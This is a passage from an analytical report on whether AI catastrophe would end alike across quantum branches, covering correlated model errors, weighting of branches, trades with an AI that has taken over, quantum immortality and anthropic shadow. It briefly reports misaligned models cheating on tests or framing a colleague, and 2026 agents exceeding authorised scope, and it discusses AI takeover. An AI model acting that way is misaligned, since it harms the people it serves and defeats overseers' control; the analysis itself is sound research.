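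Each combination was trained only once, so the results can't separate luck from the effect of the recipe. They do show that models with similar overall rates can have different faults. Two fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard questions typically differed by 0.28 on whichever of eight behaviours separated them most, about four times the difference that measurement noise would produce. Two branches might therefore both contain misaligned systems, one deceptive and the other mainly giving dangerous advice, and whether humanity survives in each could depend on which fault its systems have.

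### Models built by different companies

AI companies have different staff, data and chips, so they differ more from each other than one company would differ between two quantum branches that split yesterday. If different companies' models fail in the same way, one company's models should also fail in the same way across those branches.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one public leaderboard and 60 percent on another, about twice the baseline rates or more. More accurate models shared more errors, so the similarity may grow as systems improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3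 among human forecasters. Events that surprise everyone make some correlation unavoidable, but this is true of human forecasters too.

The evidence on harder questions is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared only about a dozen confident wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, too few to rule out chance. Some questions may also have been faulty, and others may have had one especially tempting wrong answer. To allow for tempting answers, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how often other models would pick the same wrong answer to a question and uses that as the baseline for each pair of models. This helps identify unusually similar models, but for branches, the effect of tempting answers is part of what we want to measure. If alignment has a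 wrong solution that looks right to almost every developer, developers in almost every branch will choose it.

Models can also be alike because of things that happened only in this branch. Two of Meta's models gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong, because one was based on the other. If every company built on a single model whose faults were a matter of luck, all systems in this branch would share those faults, but systems in branches that split before its training could have quite different ones. So similarity between companies' models is evidence of similarity between branches only if it comes from something the branches share, such as how networks learn or what people had written by the branching date.

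In 2026, agents from several laboratories exceeded their authorised scope. These incidents are not independent evidence that capable agents behave this way whoever builds them, because the laboratories use similar training methods and some of the same outside test providers. A mistake by one provider could let agents from more than one company escape. The shared methods are a reason to expect similar incidents in branches that split from ours today, but not in branches that split from ours ten years ago, where the field may have settled on other methods.

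### What seeds leave out

Changing a training run's random seed leaves the recipe, the laboratory and the politics the same. When Matolcsi and others argued that branches end differently, they had in mind differences such as a company hiring a more careful head of safety or a government signing a treaty. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that the choice of recipe can matter more than luck, so branches in which people make different choices may differ more than runs with different seeds.

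But comparing seeds can also exaggerate the differences between branches. A seed is a number that somebody chooses, often out of habit, so branches that split last week may well use the same one. Training would still vary by chance, because thousands of chips finish their work in a slightly different order each time, and adding numbers in a different order changes how they round. Developers can also train several versions and discard the worst, but that helps only if their tests can identify the bad ones. In the 2023 experiment with BERT, selecting the 15 percent of the smaller model's runs that did best on one set of questions improved accuracy on another set by only 0.09 percentage points.

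A branch also contains more than one powerful system. Suppose there will be 100, any one of which could cause doom if its training goes wrong. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of going wrong, humanity survives in about three branches in 100,000. If the chance is 0.01 percent, humanity survives in about 99 percent of branches. Survival and doom are both common only when the chance is near 1 percent. Otherwise, luck in separate training runs mostly averages out, and nearly all branches end the same way even though no single run is predictable. If the 100 systems were copies of one model, they would all go wrong together, so a 10 percent chance would mean doom in 10 percent of branches.

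These experiments are also far removed from doom. The misaligned models gave cruel answers, cheated on tests or framed an imaginary colleague. None could have taken control from humanity, and a model that gives a cruel answer a quarter of the time may not have any lasting goal. A system capable of taking over might be more consistent than these models, which would leave less to chance, or it might develop goals that depend on small details of its training. The experiments can't show which is true.

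### An experiment that would tell more

The most informative experiment would vary the research teams as well as the random seeds. Researchers could set 30 small alignment problems, such as training a coding agent on tasks with faulty tests without teaching it to cheat elsewhere. For each problem, 20 teams would start with the same published research and the same budget, choose their own methods and have no contact with one another. Each team would train its final system five times with different seeds, for 3,000 runs in all. Researchers would then use hidden tests to judge whether each system was safe.

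The fraction of teams that solve a problem would stand in for the share of branches in which humanity survives. The results would support Soares if each problem were solved by nearly all teams or nearly none, and his critics if most problems were solved by about half the teams. The repeated runs would show how much of the difference between teams was luck. Five seeds would be too few to compare two teams closely, since *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that detecting a difference of 6.3 percentage points takes about 11 seeds on each side, but the results could be pooled across teams.

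The researchers would also need forecasts. Before each problem, experts would predict how much work it would take, and their errors would show how uncertain people are about difficulty. The researchers would give some teams twice as much time to measure how much extra work improves the chance of success, which would put effort and difficulty on the same scale. They would then divide the spread between teams by the experts' typical error to estimate $r$.

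Even this value would apply only to small problems where failure is harmless and the tests can detect it. It would leave out wars, elections and treaties, which might make branches differ more than the teams do. The teams would also work in one branch at one time, so they would probably have read the same papers and asked the same AI systems for advice. This makes them a fair stand-in for branches that split from today, but not for branches that split decades ago.

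## Whether the surviving share changes what one should do

Measuring $r$ would be expensive, and for many decisions the answer would make no difference. Suppose that a branch where humanity survives has a value of $v$, that a doomed branch has none, and that the value of the whole is the sum over branches, each multiplied by its weight. The total is then $vF$, and a forecaster who is unsure of $F$ expects it to be

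$$E[vF] = v\,E[F] = vp$$

If someone values branches in proportion to their weight, how much she should sacrifice to raise the surviving share $F$ depends on her forecast but not on the variance of $F$ or the cross-branch correlation. Anna, Bashir and Carol all forecast a 50 percent chance of survival, so they should make the same sacrifices to raise that figure by one point. Suppose a donor can fund either a campaign that raises the surviving share by one point however hard alignment is, or research that has a 0.1 probability, by her estimate, of raising it by ten points and otherwise does nothing. She should be indifferent, because both raise the expected share by one point.

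In practice the three might still spend their money differently, because they disagree about what spending it would achieve. Anna thinks survival depends on events such as treaty talks, so she may expect more from a campaign than Carol does.

They may also disagree about whether to wait and learn more. Suppose a government could permanently cancel advanced AI, which would leave humanity alive but with only 0.6 of the value of a future with safe AI. Going ahead is worth 0.5 on all three forecasts, so all three forecasters would cancel. But if a study could reveal how neural networks learn, Carol would want to see it first. She thinks it is equally likely to show that AI is safe, in which case the government goes ahead, or unsafe, in which case it cancels. Waiting for the study is therefore worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. That is 0.2 more than cancelling now, so she would give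 up as much as a fifth of the value of a future with safe AI to see the results. Anna would give up nothing for them, because she thinks there is no shared fact to discover. She would prefer to wait and see how the talks go.

### Making sure that some branches survive

Some people don't value branches in proportion to their weight. They want to be sure that humanity survives in some branches, or in a sizable share of them, even if this doesn't raise the expected share. For them, choosing with a quantum coin may be better than choosing with a logical one.

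The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum explained this with an example that used deliberately silly numbers. A government can speed up AI research or not. One choice leads to catastrophe in 98 percent of branches and the other in none, but nobody knows which. The table compares two ways of choosing.

| Way of choosing | Surviving share | Expected surviving share | Credence that at least 40 percent survives | Credence that at least 40 percent is doomed |
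|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that lands the same way in every branch | 1 or 0.02, at even odds | 0.51 | 50% | 50% |
| A quantum coin | certainly 0.51 | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |

Expected catastrophe is 49 percent either way. An ordinary coin toss may fall in either row. Another forum user pointed out that on a long throw, air molecules can make the result largely quantum, much as collisions do in a lottery machine. To be sure of the first row, the government would have to use something like a distant digit of pi.

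The forum post compares the choice to a trolley problem in which the hostages are one's own family and one cares a little that at least one of them gets out.

But the quantum coin guarantees a doomed branch as well as a surviving one, as the last two columns of the table show. The reader who gave the example noted that if the mere existence of a surviving branch is good in itself, the mere existence of a doomed one is presumably bad in itself. Another user had no intuition that the probability of at least one surviving branch matters.

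The post's author originally wanted to ensure that humanity survives in at least one branch. The author calculated that if each of two branches has an independent 50 percent chance of doom, the chance that at least one survives is 75 percent. Randomising the colour of a house would not make the outcomes independent, so the author suggested randomising large decisions, such as whether a big charity should fund OpenAI. In a later note, the author reported being less excited about the idea, for two reasons that readers had raised.

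One objection is that there are so many branches that some almost certainly survive anyway. A single quantum coin at most doubles the number of kinds of future, while any sensible estimate of how many branches survive is uncertain by a huge number of orders of magnitude, so doubling would hardly ever make the difference between no surviving branches and one. This seems decisive against the original aim of ensuring that some branch survives. It doesn't apply to the second row of the table, where the coin secures half of the weight.

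The other reason is that quantum events already affect which children are born, so branches will diverge without anyone deliberately causing it. That takes decades, so a government choosing a policy this year can't rely on it.

The better objection is that people usually have some idea which option is best, and randomising means sometimes choosing the other one. If officials in the example had a credence of 0.6 that one policy was the safe one, adopting it in every branch would give an expected share of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.608$, while a fair quantum coin would still give 0.51. As a compromise, they could use a quantum device that picks the better-looking policy with a weight of 0.8. The expected share would be about 0.57, and at least a fifth of the weight would survive whichever policy was safe. Avoiding the risk of losing nearly everything would therefore lower the expected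 share by about four percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse they think it is to lose nearly everything than to lose most of it.

Some gambles are worth taking even without such a preference. One forum user imagined that humanity needs 500 units of progress and is on course for 409. A 1 percent chance of 501 is better than a certain 409. That gamble raises the expected surviving share from 0 to 1 percent, so Anna, Bashir and Carol should all take it, whether an electron or a digit of pi decides the outcome.

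### People in low-weight branches

The reasoning so far discounts harm to people in branches with little weight. In *Decisions, Decisions* (2008), the philosopher Huw Price doubts that this is justified. In a single world, the obvious reason to discount an unlikely harm is that it probably won't happen to anybody. If many-worlds is true, the harm happens in some branch, and the people who suffer it are as real as everyone else.

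Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to copy his left leg, reverse the copy and attach it. The risks are small, and it seems rational to accept them. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the leg they need from the copy, and leave a legless twin in another ward. He is much less happy about this, even if he is certain to be the one with two legs. He is no happier when he hears that the other ward is in another branch with very low weight.

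Price argues against David Deutsch's proposal, later developed by Wallace, that a rational person in a branching world must maximise the sum of the branches' values, each weighted by the branch's squared amplitude. He thinks that rationality tells people how to pursue their preferences, not which preferences to have. Many-worlds gives people something new to have preferences about, the whole collection of branches. Ranking collections by their weighted sums is one such preference, and a person with a different one isn't irrational.

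Price also compares the choice to one that affects several children. The person choosing needs probabilities if only one child will be alive later and nobody knows which, but she needs an idea of what is fair between them if all of them will be alive. On Price's view, many-worlds turns the first kind of problem into the second. A weighted sum allows a terrible loss for a few people if enough others gain slightly, and many people reject that as a rule for dividing things. Price suggests that someone in a branching world might refuse to knowingly let any of her descendants fall below some minimum, or might mind unequal bad luck more than unequal good luck.

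This could matter to a laboratory that wants to release a system with a 10 percent risk of doom because the benefits would be enormous. If Carol's kind of opinion is right, the laboratory is gambling with everybody's life, whereas if Anna's is right, it is knowingly sacrificing the people in branches with a tenth of the total weight so that the rest can benefit. Someone who shares Price's sense of fairness may find the second worse, even though the forecast is the same. She may object to the quantum coin for the same reason, since it guarantees that the government sacrifices somebody.

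Weight can't be irrelevant, though. Almost any policy leaves humanity alive in some branches and dead in others, if one includes branches with a weight of $10^{-2400}$. Someone who gave all branches equal importance would struggle to distinguish a policy that kills nearly everyone from one that saves nearly everyone. It would also seem that she could do a lot of good by measuring electrons, since every measurement makes more branches with people in them. Price offers his suggestions only as examples and doesn't claim to have a replacement for the weighted sum. His argument is stronger against adding up gains and losses than against letting weight count at all.

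### Linear and logarithmic values

A person can care about the weight of the surviving branches without valuing it in proportion. She might think that losing half of that weight is equally bad however much there was to begin with. Her values are then logarithmic in $F$, so a fall from 1 to 1/2 is as bad for her as a fall from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000.

A commenter on LessWrong worked out that such a person should bet differently when some of the coins are logical and others are quantum. The example was a dilemma about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, where the logical coin stood for which laws of physics are true. Roughly, the logical coin decides for every branch whether tails is deadly, and then somebody throws a quantum coin ten times. If tails is deadly, the first tails kills the players. If it is harmless, the first tails shows the players that they are safe. The players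 may quit after the first throw if it lands heads, but quitting kills them in three quarters of the branches where they do it.

| Strategy | Surviving share if tails is deadly | Surviving share if tails is harmless | Expected share | Average number of halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never quit | 0.001 | 1 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Quit if the first throw is heads | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.8 |

Players with linear values should never quit, because continuing gives a higher expected share, but players with logarithmic values should quit to avoid the case where the share halves ten times.

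Another commenter objected that the death rates were fixed at 50 percent and 62.5 percent, so taking logarithms couldn't change which was larger. The commenter also thought the formula overlooked the half of the player's branches that were immune to tails. But the coin that decides immunity is logical, so there is a 50 percent chance that every branch is immune and a 50 percent chance that none is. If that coin were quantum too, the surviving share would be known with certainty, either 0.50 or 0.375 depending on the strategy, and nobody would have a reason to quit.

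The game resembles a decision about whether to stop developing AI, if stopping requires a sacrifice and the danger depends on a fact that is the same in every branch. In that case, people with logarithmic values should be more willing than others to make the sacrifice, but they should be no more willing than others if the danger varies between branches by chance.

Logarithmic values have some strange consequences. They make raising the surviving share from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-75}$ worth 25 times as much as raising it from one half to 1, because the share doubles 25 times instead of once. If alignment may be nearly hopeless, people with these values should spend most of their effort on raising a negligible share to one that is still negligible.

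One also can't value a branch without knowing about the others. Suppose a person's own branch and its descendants carry half of the weight, and she can save all of it. If humanity survives throughout the other half, she raises the total from one half to 1, which is one doubling. If only a thousandth of the other half survives, she raises the total from about 0.0005 to 0.5, which is about ten doublings. If each doubling is worth the same, she should work ten times as hard, or accept ten times the sacrifice, when she believes that the people in the other branches are dead. Anyone who wants to be sure that some branches survive has a milder version of this problem, and only values that are linear in the surviving share avoid it altogether.

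### Paying for rescue in other branches

The surviving share also matters if survivors can rescue people in other branches. Matolcsi proposed that if humanity builds a superintelligence that does what people want, it should simulate many societies that are about to build AI. When an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators would give it ten real planets if it leaves the people alone and changes its own code so that it will never harm them. Otherwise it would get at most a server to run on. An AI that has just taken over a real world can't tell whether it is in one of the simulations. By sparing the people, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated.

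Soares and others thought that the simulations added little, and that the real content was a trade between branches. The limit on such a trade is easy to derive. Let the surviving branches have a weight of $w$ and the doomed ones $1-w$, and suppose that the AI wants as much matter as possible, counted by weight, for some purpose of its own. The survivors offer it a fraction $x$ of the matter in their branches, and it gives up a fraction $y$ of the matter in the doomed ones. The AI gains $wx$ and loses $(1-w)y$, so it accepts only if

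$$y \le \frac{w}{1-w}\,x \le \frac{w}{1-w}$$

because the survivors can't offer more than everything. When $w$ is Soares's $2^{-75}$, the limit is about $2.6 \times 10^{-23}$, which buys less than one star if there are fewer than about $4 \times 10^{22}$ within reach.

One star would more than compensate the AI for giving up the Earth, but the AI may also have to delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies becomes unreachable each year. If alien civilisations are expanding towards us, Matolcsi thinks the AI could lose as much as a hundred-millionth of everything it could otherwise reach for each year of delay.

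| Weight of the surviving branches | Most they could buy in a doomed branch | What that would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | a quarter of the matter | far more than anyone needs |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | a year's delay at Matolcsi's higher estimate |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | half a year's delay at the lower one |
| $2^{-75}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-23}$ | about one star |

If the trade works, the number of people left alive no longer depends only on the expected share. Soares argued that a 20 percent chance of survival leaves survivors able to trade if $F$ is certainly 0.2, but not if nearly all branches are doomed. (The spared people would still live in doomed branches as this report uses the word, because humanity would have lost control for good.) The trade also makes a quantum coin look better, since survivors in the branches it saves could trade for the lives of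 people in the others.

Survivors may not want to make the trade. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, and thinks twice as much matter gives twice as many, gains nothing from it. Even on the best terms the AI would accept, she gives up exactly as much matter as she gets back, weighted by the quantum share of each branch. Matolcsi agrees that such a person should refuse. He wants to make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he would like to commit his future self to it now, before he has survived and stopped worrying. The LessWrong user Wei Dai compared this to a child promising to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, a promise the adult will probably ignore. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well keep the promise if it were for one part in a hundred million of his money.

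Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that has taken over can also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it is safe to ignore ours. If humanity was always very unlikely to win, the AI can do so with much more matter than humans would have. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources, and that the main expense is what is given to the AI in exchange for the Earth. Some people would give up much more than one planet for the Earth, but an AI that values all matter equally would not.

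Soares also objected that survivors can't know which AIs to pay. They would have to guess what the dead civilisations were like, and would spread their payments over an enormous number of plausible ones that never existed. If they were 50 bits short of identifying the real ones, their payments would be about $2^{50}$ times less effective. Matolcsi then offered him a bet, and while they were working out the terms, Soares withdrew much of this objection. He accepted that simulators, instead of guessing, might watch for real species in their own part of the universe that were about to build a hostile AI, and use those.

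Even if trades of this kind work, they may not affect what anyone should do today. In the discussion under Matolcsi's essay, the user habryka described them as multiplying success without changing which outcomes are better. The more branches in which people align AI, the more there is to trade with, so people should still work on aligning it. That seems right about what people should work on, but it is less clear how hard they should work on it, since someone who cares only that people stay alive, and is confident that $F$ is at least one in a million, would have less to worry about.

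### Insurance between civilisations

If nearly all branches that start from today are doomed, humanity's own survivors are too poor to help, but Greenblatt suggested that other civilisations could. For example, the inhabitants of many planets might all think they have about an even chance of losing control to AI. Each planet could find out by further thought that its real chance is close to 0 or 1, but none has done so yet. They would all gain by promising now that whoever survives will pay the AIs that defeated the others.

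Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* explains that when two parties dislike risk and the risks to their wealth are imperfectly correlated, there is in principle some insurance deal that both prefer to no deal. Branches of one civilisation that split today may fail together, so they make poor partners for such a deal. Civilisations on different planets might make better partners because they have different histories.

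Soares illustrates the idea by supposing that every surviving civilisation spends a millionth of its resources on the scheme, that one civilisation in a thousand survives, and that AIs demand a thousand times the basic amount because dealing at a distance is difficult. Each doomed civilisation then gets $10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-12}$ of its universe. That is tens of billions of stars, but at Ord's rate it covers less than two days of delay. To cover a year, surviving civilisations would have to spend about one part in five thousand of their resources.

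Soares replied that he expects the failures to be "hypercorrelated". Much of his credence in doom is in cases where a civilisation like dath ilan could cope with AI and one like ours isn't close to coping. In those cases, pooling with aliens who look as badly prepared as we do is hardly better than pooling with all the human histories that have split off in the last 12,000 years. If the surviving fraction were $10^{-15}$ rather than one in a thousand, each doomed civilisation would get less than a twentieth of a star. Greenblatt thought this too pessimistic and guessed that even if the facts about alignment were quite bad, more than one in a thousand of the similar-looking civilisations would keep control.

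Soares also doubted that a competent civilisation would join such an arrangement, since people don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour. Greenblatt replied that they would have agreed to at age ten, before anyone had started smoking. Soares answered that the offer was only good for those who didn't think about how competent they were. He would consider such terms for a bet on a late digit of pi, but a civilisation's competence affects how it reasons about everything, so he didn't see how it could ignore that competence while judging the offer, or why it should want to.

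Another participant pointed out that the parties would be the superintelligences that succeed present-day civilisations, not the civilisations themselves. Such a superintelligence could examine its makers' whole history and still decline to use the logical facts that determine how such histories end, much as it could decline to look up a digit of pi. This participant put the chance that humanity survives a takeover to a substantial extent through some such scheme at about 30 percent, provided that no method requiring fewer resources had already saved it. By Soares's numbers, this depends heavily on the correlation between civilisations, and people know even less about that correlation than about the one between branches.

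Matolcsi thought that anyone who decides to pay is partly saving himself, since his decision is evidence that luckier people elsewhere decide the same. Soares compared this to a child who sees a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning house and says he would do it too if he were big and strong. The child's good intentions contribute almost nothing to the rescue. Matolcsi allowed that the comparison might apply to an alien or dath ilan, but not to a branch with the same people with the same genes, who would reason in much the same way.

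### Why a fixed outcome does not make effort pointless

If $F$ is almost certainly close to 0 or 1, trying to change it may seem hopeless. When Matolcsi pressed him on this, Soares asked whether someone who didn't know if their completely deterministic universe would live or die should give up on it just because its fate was already determined.

The argument for giving up is old. Critics of the Stoics said that if a patient is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he needn't bother. Chrysippus answered that the patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because he does, so fate doesn't make the call unnecessary.

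Work on alignment can likewise help settle the outcome in nearly every branch, because reasoning, unlike noise, tends to come out the same way across branches. Suppose a safety researcher writes a memo tonight arguing that her laboratory should test its next model for another month, and suppose those tests would make the difference between survival and doom. When the director reads it next week, it convinces him in 98 percent of the branches that have split off since it was written. In the rest, he has slept badly and skims it. The memo raises the surviving share from close to 0 to 0.98. After the director has read it, an observer could truthfully say that small chance events would almost never have changed the result, yet the researcher changed it in nearly every branch. She doesn't need an unusual decision theory to take credit, because all of those branches split after she wrote the memo.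 If she had tossed a quantum coin to decide whether to write it, the share would have been about 0.49.

The threshold model confirms that effort is worth at least as much when branches end alike. Suppose people in every branch do more work than they otherwise would, by an amount $e$ on the same scale as the difficulty $D$. The surviving share becomes $\Phi((e-D)/r)$, and its expected value is

$$E[F] = \Phi\left(\frac{e}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right)$$

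For the forecaster whose uncertainty about difficulty is a factor of eight, about 23 percent more work by everyone is a shift of 0.1 on this scale. If $r$ is 1, so that branches differ a great deal, this raises the expected share from 50 to 52.8 percent. If $r$ is 0.03, it raises the share to 54 percent, and nearly all of the gain comes from a 4 percent credence that the difficulty lies in the narrow band where the extra work turns almost certain doom into almost certain survival. Outside that band the work achieves practically nothing. This is consistent with Soares's remark that his choices matter because of the cases where survival is sensitive to them. The tiny effect of a quantum accident to one researcher is therefore weak evidence about what many researchers can do together.

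Some decisions would differ between branches. A director who found the arguments evenly balanced might go by his mood, and the branches would then divide much as they would after a coin toss. A researcher who wants to influence the decision across all the branches therefore does better to make an argument strong enough to persuade the director even when he is tired than to hope that his mood favours it.

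A forecaster who thinks the outcome is nearly settled might still choose different work. RussellThor, who considered only the cases where alignment is almost impossible or easy, concluded that much effort should go into preventing misuse of weaker systems. This follows if those are the only cases. But in the model with $r$ at 0.03, all of the benefit of more alignment work comes from cases of intermediate difficulty, which have a credence of only a few percent. Whether someone should spend the next year on alignment or misuse depends on how that credence compares with the chance that one person or organisation can prevent a war or an accident in a world where alignment is not the problem.

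## What survival would tell the survivors

If people in some branch get through the development of advanced AI, they will want to know whether they were ever in much danger. Suppose that beforehand they had even credence in two hypotheses. If alignment is easy, humanity survives in 99 percent of the branch weight, and if it is hard, in 1 percent. Survival is then 99 times likelier if alignment is easy, so a survivor's credence that it was easy should be

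$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 0.99$$

What survivors should believe depends as much on their starting credence as on their survival. Someone who gave the easy hypothesis only a 1 percent chance beforehand should give it 50 percent after surviving, so survival gives a thorough pessimist reason to become unsure, but not optimistic.

Like the forecasters who heard from an oracle that one branch had survived, survivors know that one branch survived, but that branch is their own. What they should conclude about other branches therefore depends on how correlated survival is across branches, as it did for Anna, Bashir and Carol.

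If alignment was hard, the few survivors who reason this way will be 99 percent sure of something false. Their reasoning is still sound, because 99 percent of survivors who follow the rule are right when survivors are counted across both hypotheses, weighted by the credence in each.

### A digit of pi and seven coins

The economist James Miller devised a puzzle about this kind of inference. He and Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and extinction risks, describe it in *Quantum Immortality*. Before going to sleep, a man guesses the tenth digit of pi, which he doesn't know. During the night, experimenters toss seven quantum coins. They kill him in his sleep unless his guess was right or all seven coins land heads.

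His guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of saving him if it is wrong. His chance of waking up is therefore

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{128} \approx 0.107$$

and if he does wake up, his credence that he guessed right should be $0.1/0.107$, or about 93 percent. The table shows what to expect if 12,800 people play, each guessing a different digit of pi.

| | Guessed right | Guessed wrong |
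|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,280 | 11,520 |
| Survivors whose coins all landed heads | 10 | 90 |
| Survivors with at least one tail | 1,270 | 0 |

Of the 1,370 survivors, 1,280 guessed right. But a survivor who sees seven heads should go back to a 10 percent chance that he guessed right, because he would have survived whatever he had guessed. If he sees a tail, he can be certain that he guessed right.

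Miller compares the digit to the question of whether AI is as dangerous as people who expect doom believe, and the coins to luck. The digit is a logical coin, and alignment difficulty is roughly one too. Someone might have a credence of 0.1 that AI is not very dangerous, and think that if it is very dangerous, humanity survives in one branch in 128. If she finds herself alive afterwards and knows nothing else, she should be about 93 percent sure that the danger was small.

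In practice, survivors would know a good deal about how they survived. If a war destroyed the world's chip factories before anyone could build a dangerous system, or a treaty stopped development everywhere, people would have survived whether alignment was easy or hard, so their survival would not be evidence either way. But if several companies built superintelligence with ordinary methods and nothing went wrong, survivors would have strong evidence that alignment was easy.

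Miller thinks the puzzle could matter for investment. If AI is very dangerous and humanity survives by luck, AI will probably have become very powerful, and shares in a company like Microsoft should do well. An investor benefits only if she survives, so she needs to know whether she is more likely to survive through luck or because the danger was small. By the ordinary calculation, using Miller's numbers, an investment that pays off only after a lucky escape would have to return about fourteen times as much as one that pays off only if the danger was small to be equally attractive.

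### Being certain of survival

The puzzle is a problem for people who believe in quantum immortality, the idea that a person's experience never ends because some branch always contains a living continuation of her. Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, treats this as a special case of a broader idea that doesn't need quantum mechanics. If the universe is large enough, it contains copies of everyone, and some copy always lives on, so the person does too if a copy counts as the same person.

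A believer who plays Miller's game is certain that he will wake up and that, when he does, he will be 93 percent sure he guessed the digit correctly. If he is certain to have that credence later, and for good reasons, it seems he should have it now. But if he got out of bed now and looked up the digit, he would find nine times out of ten that he was wrong. With twenty coins instead of seven, the same reasoning would make him more than 99.999 percent sure of a digit he had picked at random.

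An ordinary player doesn't have this problem. He expects to wake up with probability 0.107, and he would then be 93.4 percent sure of his guess. With probability 0.893 he doesn't wake up, and then the guess was certainly wrong. His average credence over both outcomes is $0.107 \times 0.934 = 0.1$, the credence he started with. The believer gets a different answer only because he leaves out the cases in which he dies.

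Miller and Turchin discuss three responses. A believer in quantum immortality can give up on estimating probabilities, or ignore his belief when he estimates them. He can accept that a threat to kill him makes him good at guessing digits of pi. Or he can say that quantum immortality affects only things that vary between branches, so it raises his expectation of seven heads but can't change the digit. On this view, future luck may already be visible in the present, which Miller and Turchin call a "future anthropic shadow". ("Anthropic" refers to what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe something.) They take this response seriously because they find the other two unsatisfactory. In the journal version, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that someone who expects doom and believes in quantum immortality has to reject simple Bayesian reasoning or go beyond it.

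Turchin considers an argument that the believer should expect to see seven heads. The guess has a 90 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the believer is still certain to survive, and only the coins can save him, so he should be 90 percent sure that he will wake up to seven heads. Turchin calls this reasoning path-dependent because it follows each possible path forward and doesn't compare the survivors at the end. It avoids predicting the digit in advance, but only 100 of the 1,370 survivors in the table saw seven heads, so survivors who bet on seven heads at odds based on 90 percent would lose heavily.

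The future anthropic shadow has the same fault. Miller and Turchin's example is a war over Taiwan, which would slow AI by cutting off the supply of chips. Suppose such a war happens in 10 percent of the branch weight, and humanity survives in half of the branches with a war and in 5 percent of the others. Then about 53 percent of the surviving weight has a war in its past. Survivors will often say the war saved them, but people today should still give it a probability of 10 percent, because what happens later in a branch doesn't change how much weight has a war.

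One commenter compared believing in quantum immortality to meeting a genie who truthfully says that you will live forever. That guarantee would justify betting on a war over Taiwan, but many-worlds implies only that somebody like you will be alive in some branch. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* nevertheless applies the idea to forecasting and describes two events that might set AI back by years or decades: a war between the United States and China, or an act of bioterrorism linked to AI. Either could happen, but the fact that an event would help humanity survive isn't evidence that it will happen. Miller and Turchin themselves noted that there was no chip shortage and that Nvidia looked set to make 3 million of its H100 AI chips in 2024.

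The simplest reply to quantum immortality is that branches in which a person dies count by their weight, like any other risk of death. A user in the LessWrong discussion *Looking for answers about quantum immortality* pointed out that furniture could in theory turn into a hungry tiger through quantum tunnelling, but that this is so unlikely that nobody should spend much time on it. Someone who ignored the branches in which she dies would accept a pound each night for letting a quantum coin decide whether she is killed in her sleep. After a month, she would have thirty pounds in about a billionth of the branches, measured by weight, and be dead in the rest. A defender of quantum immortality conceded that this was a bad policy, but said the idea was a prediction about what one will observe, not advice about what to do.

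A prediction that one will certainly survive normally affects what one should do, so the two are hard to keep separate. If a government believed such a prediction, its decision-makers would see no AI project as a threat to their own lives. A person may care that humanity survives in some branch, but that preference gives her no reason to expect to be in that branch.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

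People sometimes argue that survivors can learn nothing from having survived, because they could not have observed anything else. The best-known version concerns natural disasters. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) points out that nobody can find a catastrophe in Earth's past that would have prevented people from existing. It calls the range of catastrophes hidden in this way the anthropic shadow, and argues that this leads people to underestimate the risk of such catastrophes.

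In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has an even chance of happening in any million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Among worlds where people are still alive after a million years, the fraction that have had an eruption is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The actual chance is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows as the eruptions get deadlier, and if nobody could survive one, anyone alive would find none in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give people no confidence about the rate of events that nobody could survive. They therefore reject a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

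Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors in a dangerous world will usually have seen fewer eruptions than one would expect. But dangerous worlds seldom have survivors, so being alive is evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so people should expect the true rate to be close to the rate they observe.

Suppose life has lasted for eleven periods of a million years each, and exactly one of them had an eruption. The table compares a true eruption chance of 1/2 per period with a true chance of 1/11, with the chance of surviving each eruption still 10 percent.

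| Evidence | Chance per period that it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| Given that it survived, exactly one period had an eruption | 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

The evidence as a whole strongly favours the rate in the historical record, though someone who looks only at the middle row will think that the true danger is much greater.

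Thomas also imagines a woman on Mars, where there are no eruptions. She studies the Earth's history and finds that life there has survived for a very long time. She could have found that an eruption had ended it, so she can count its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. Her contemporary on Earth knows the same facts. The only difference is that he knows he is the one on Earth, which gives him no further evidence about volcanoes.

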